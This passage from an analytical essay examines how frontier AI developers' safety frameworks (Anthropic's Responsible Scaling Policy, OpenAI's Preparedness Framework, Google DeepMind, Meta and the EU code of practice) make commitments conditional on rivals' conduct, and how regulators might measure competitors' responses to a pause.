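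The same months also fit the replacement model. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 while OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Some users of Anthropic's models might otherwise have chosen OpenAI's. But Anthropic might have released both models when it did even if OpenAI had kept to its schedule. Both companies went on releasing frontier models and said they meant to slow the work rather than stop it.

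OpenAI says that it lost ground to competitors by pausing. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI offers the pause as an example of a safety decision it had to take without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It probably did lose ground, but that would have happened even if its rivals had kept working at the same pace. The loss is therefore not evidence that rivals replaced the work OpenAI held back. A counterfactual charge would depend on whether they sped up.

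Investors' reactions are also weak evidence of how rivals would respond. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day it announced the delay, which would be surprising if many investors believed rivals would take much of its business. However, the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and Amodei's essay that day also covered proposed legislation. The delay affects a future model, so customers had lost nothing yet, and any gain for rivals might not appear until 2027.

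### What it would take to measure a response

In all these cases, there are records of what rivals did after a developer slowed down, but not of what they would have done otherwise. Their private plans are the closest thing to that missing record. A regulator could require every developer to file its training schedule, release dates and planned testing time every few months, then compare those plans with what happened after a rival paused. If Birch moved a planned June release to April when Alder stopped, that would suggest replacement, while adding a month of tests would suggest matching. Plans also change for many other reasons, so the regulator would need to know how often they change when no rival has paused.

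Unplanned interruptions could also provide evidence. When a data centre fails or a court suspends a product, the timing doesn't depend on rivals' plans. Usage records would then show how many customers moved to a competitor and how many waited. But a week's outage would reveal only a short-run response, like the hourly swings in demand that Holland and colleagues used for electricity, because rivals don't build data centres or rewrite their safety rules in response to such a brief interruption.

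A replacement rate for activity is still not enough to calculate the charge. The regulator also needs to know how much risk would come with rivals' additional work, so she would want records of their safeguards, testing hours and incidents as well as their chips and customers. Because there are so few developers and pauses, the result would be a wide range. She would do better to publish that range than a single figure from it, for the same reason that land-use modellers should.

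Outside evaluators may be the most practical source of this information. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had a year earlier, WPXI reports. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year before. Reviewing several companies this way, before and after one of them paused, would come much closer to measuring how the others respond. The evaluators would need permission to compare what they saw at each company, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and would need government support.

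They would also need a common measure of progress. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own values, but InfoCom reports that they come from internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. A rival could not yet use perplexity values to prove that it was slowing down.

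### The marginal-risk test for open models

Developers already use judgements about rivals in their safety rules without waiting for such data. They rely on a comparison called marginal risk, which became prominent in a dispute about open models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that critics should ask how much an open model adds to what a criminal could already do with existing technology, such as a web search or a closed model, instead of blaming the model for everything the criminal might do with it.

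Their test starts with a specific threat, the existing risk from it and the existing defences against it. The analyst then looks for evidence of additional, or marginal, risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions. They applied the test to misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that the research of the time was not enough to determine the marginal risk.

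This is a reasonable way to judge the release of one model when the alternatives are fixed. A search engine, for example, does not become more dangerous because somebody publishes a model's weights. But Williams and colleagues found at least six safety frameworks in which companies apply the test to one another. The alternatives are then not fixed, because they are rivals' models, which the rivals may have released after making the same comparison.

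### Anthropic's conditional commitments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. In version 3.4, in force since July, the company commits to maintaining or improving its current protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It does not promise to follow the more ambitious recommendations if its rivals do not.

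Two commitments to delay depend on competitors. Both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or have plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
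- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.

Anthropic makes a weaker commitment about individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts one that is much better than Anthropic's and feasible for Anthropic to adopt, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

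Neither commitment to delay applies if one competitor has a highly capable model and poor safeguards. Since version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic has said that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and in the current version it adds that it would strongly consider doing so, but it has not promised to. If American companies are usually only a few months apart, few will ever have a significant lead, so the first commitment may also seldom matter.

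If every developer adopted the second commitment, each would have to maintain good safeguards only as long as all the others did. A rule of this kind can help to preserve existing restraint, but it doesn't require anyone to go first.

Anthropic judges for itself how its rivals compare, and it warns that it will often lack the information to do so. But every three to six months it also publishes a risk report that assesses the absolute risk remaining after its safeguards. It promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk rivals' models already pose.

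If Anthropic finds the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to go ahead, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how that comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Normally, approval from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy is enough, but if the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

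This resembles the two-step rule, under which a comparison with rivals may influence a decision but may not reduce the recorded risk, but Anthropic has no allowance to stay within. It can report a high risk, explain that its rivals are as bad, get the two approvals and carry on. It must get outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information from the public version, or when the Trust asks for it.

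### OpenAI's clause and its unfinished rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI added its clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs its safeguards. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to the four conditions that Williams and colleagues examined. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

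OpenAI's rule deals with ignorance better than Anthropic's does. OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed before it may weaken a safeguard, so if it cannot tell what a rival has done, its safeguards stay. Anthropic has to have clear or strong evidence about its rivals before its commitments to delay apply, so if it cannot tell, it has no such commitment. (The comparison covers only these clauses. Anthropic's unconditional protections continue whatever it knows about other companies.)

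OpenAI itself decides whether its conditions are met. It must publicly announce any adjustment to its requirements, but the reports it describes under the framework cover a model's capabilities and safeguards rather than the total risk. Readers therefore wouldn't learn how much risk its systems carried after the change.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is changing. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit Californian and European law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The rewrite that Constantin reported in August had not yet appeared when OpenAI rated Astra's cyber abilities on 1 September. The framework link in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still leads to the April 2025 announcement that contains the clause.

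At the end of that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its new training practices. These practices center on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced them and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development. It is not yet clear whether the rewritten framework will keep the clause about rivals.

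### Google DeepMind, Meta and the European code

In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry because they would do much less for society if only one company applied them. Its own adoption of them may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones, a judgement it makes itself. It aims to inform governments if a model reaches a dangerous capability and poses a serious risk that safeguards do not contain. That is useful, but it is not a public account of the company's total risk.

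Meta's 2025 framework allowed for rivals at an earlier stage, by requiring that a threat scenario depend on "this particular model". Meta decided whether a model met this condition. If Meta took a rival's equally dangerous model as evidence that the condition wasn't met, the gross risk could disappear from the assessment as well as from the decision.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, uses a safer kind of comparison. A company that signs the code need not commission outside evaluators for a particular risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that has already passed a full assessment. The company has to know the reference model well, so it will usually choose one of its own. It therefore can't skip outside evaluation just because a rival is careless. The company makes the comparison first but must send its risk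 assessment to the EU's AI Office, which can question it. The public may see only a summary.

### Reasons for conditional promises

Besides the collective action problem, Anthropic had another reason for giving up its unconditional promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, explains that under the old policy, reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, which could mislead people about the risk.

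This argument also counts against gross charges, since a company that loses nothing by admitting a danger may be more candid about it. But a conditional promise gives a company that wants to go ahead an incentive to decide that its rivals are close behind or careless. If managers will be tempted to misjudge something either way, it seems better for it to be their own systems, which an outside evaluator can inspect, than their rivals' intentions, which they cannot observe.

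Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since asked for common rules. OpenAI argues that shared standards would let companies be cautious without falling behind rivals. It wants to keep competition, which its *People must remain in control of the future* credits with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Its proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. Anthropic's Amodei is more specific. Mathur reports that the law he proposes would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model whose risks they judged unacceptable.

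If a law of this kind or a risk budget were enforced, the replacement rate would matter mainly for developers the regulator could not reach. Such developers are also one of Amodei's reasons for not stopping AI development altogether, because he believes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its security recommendations. At the highest threshold, it recommends that a developer protect its models against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, but developers inside the regime need not treat one another as threats.
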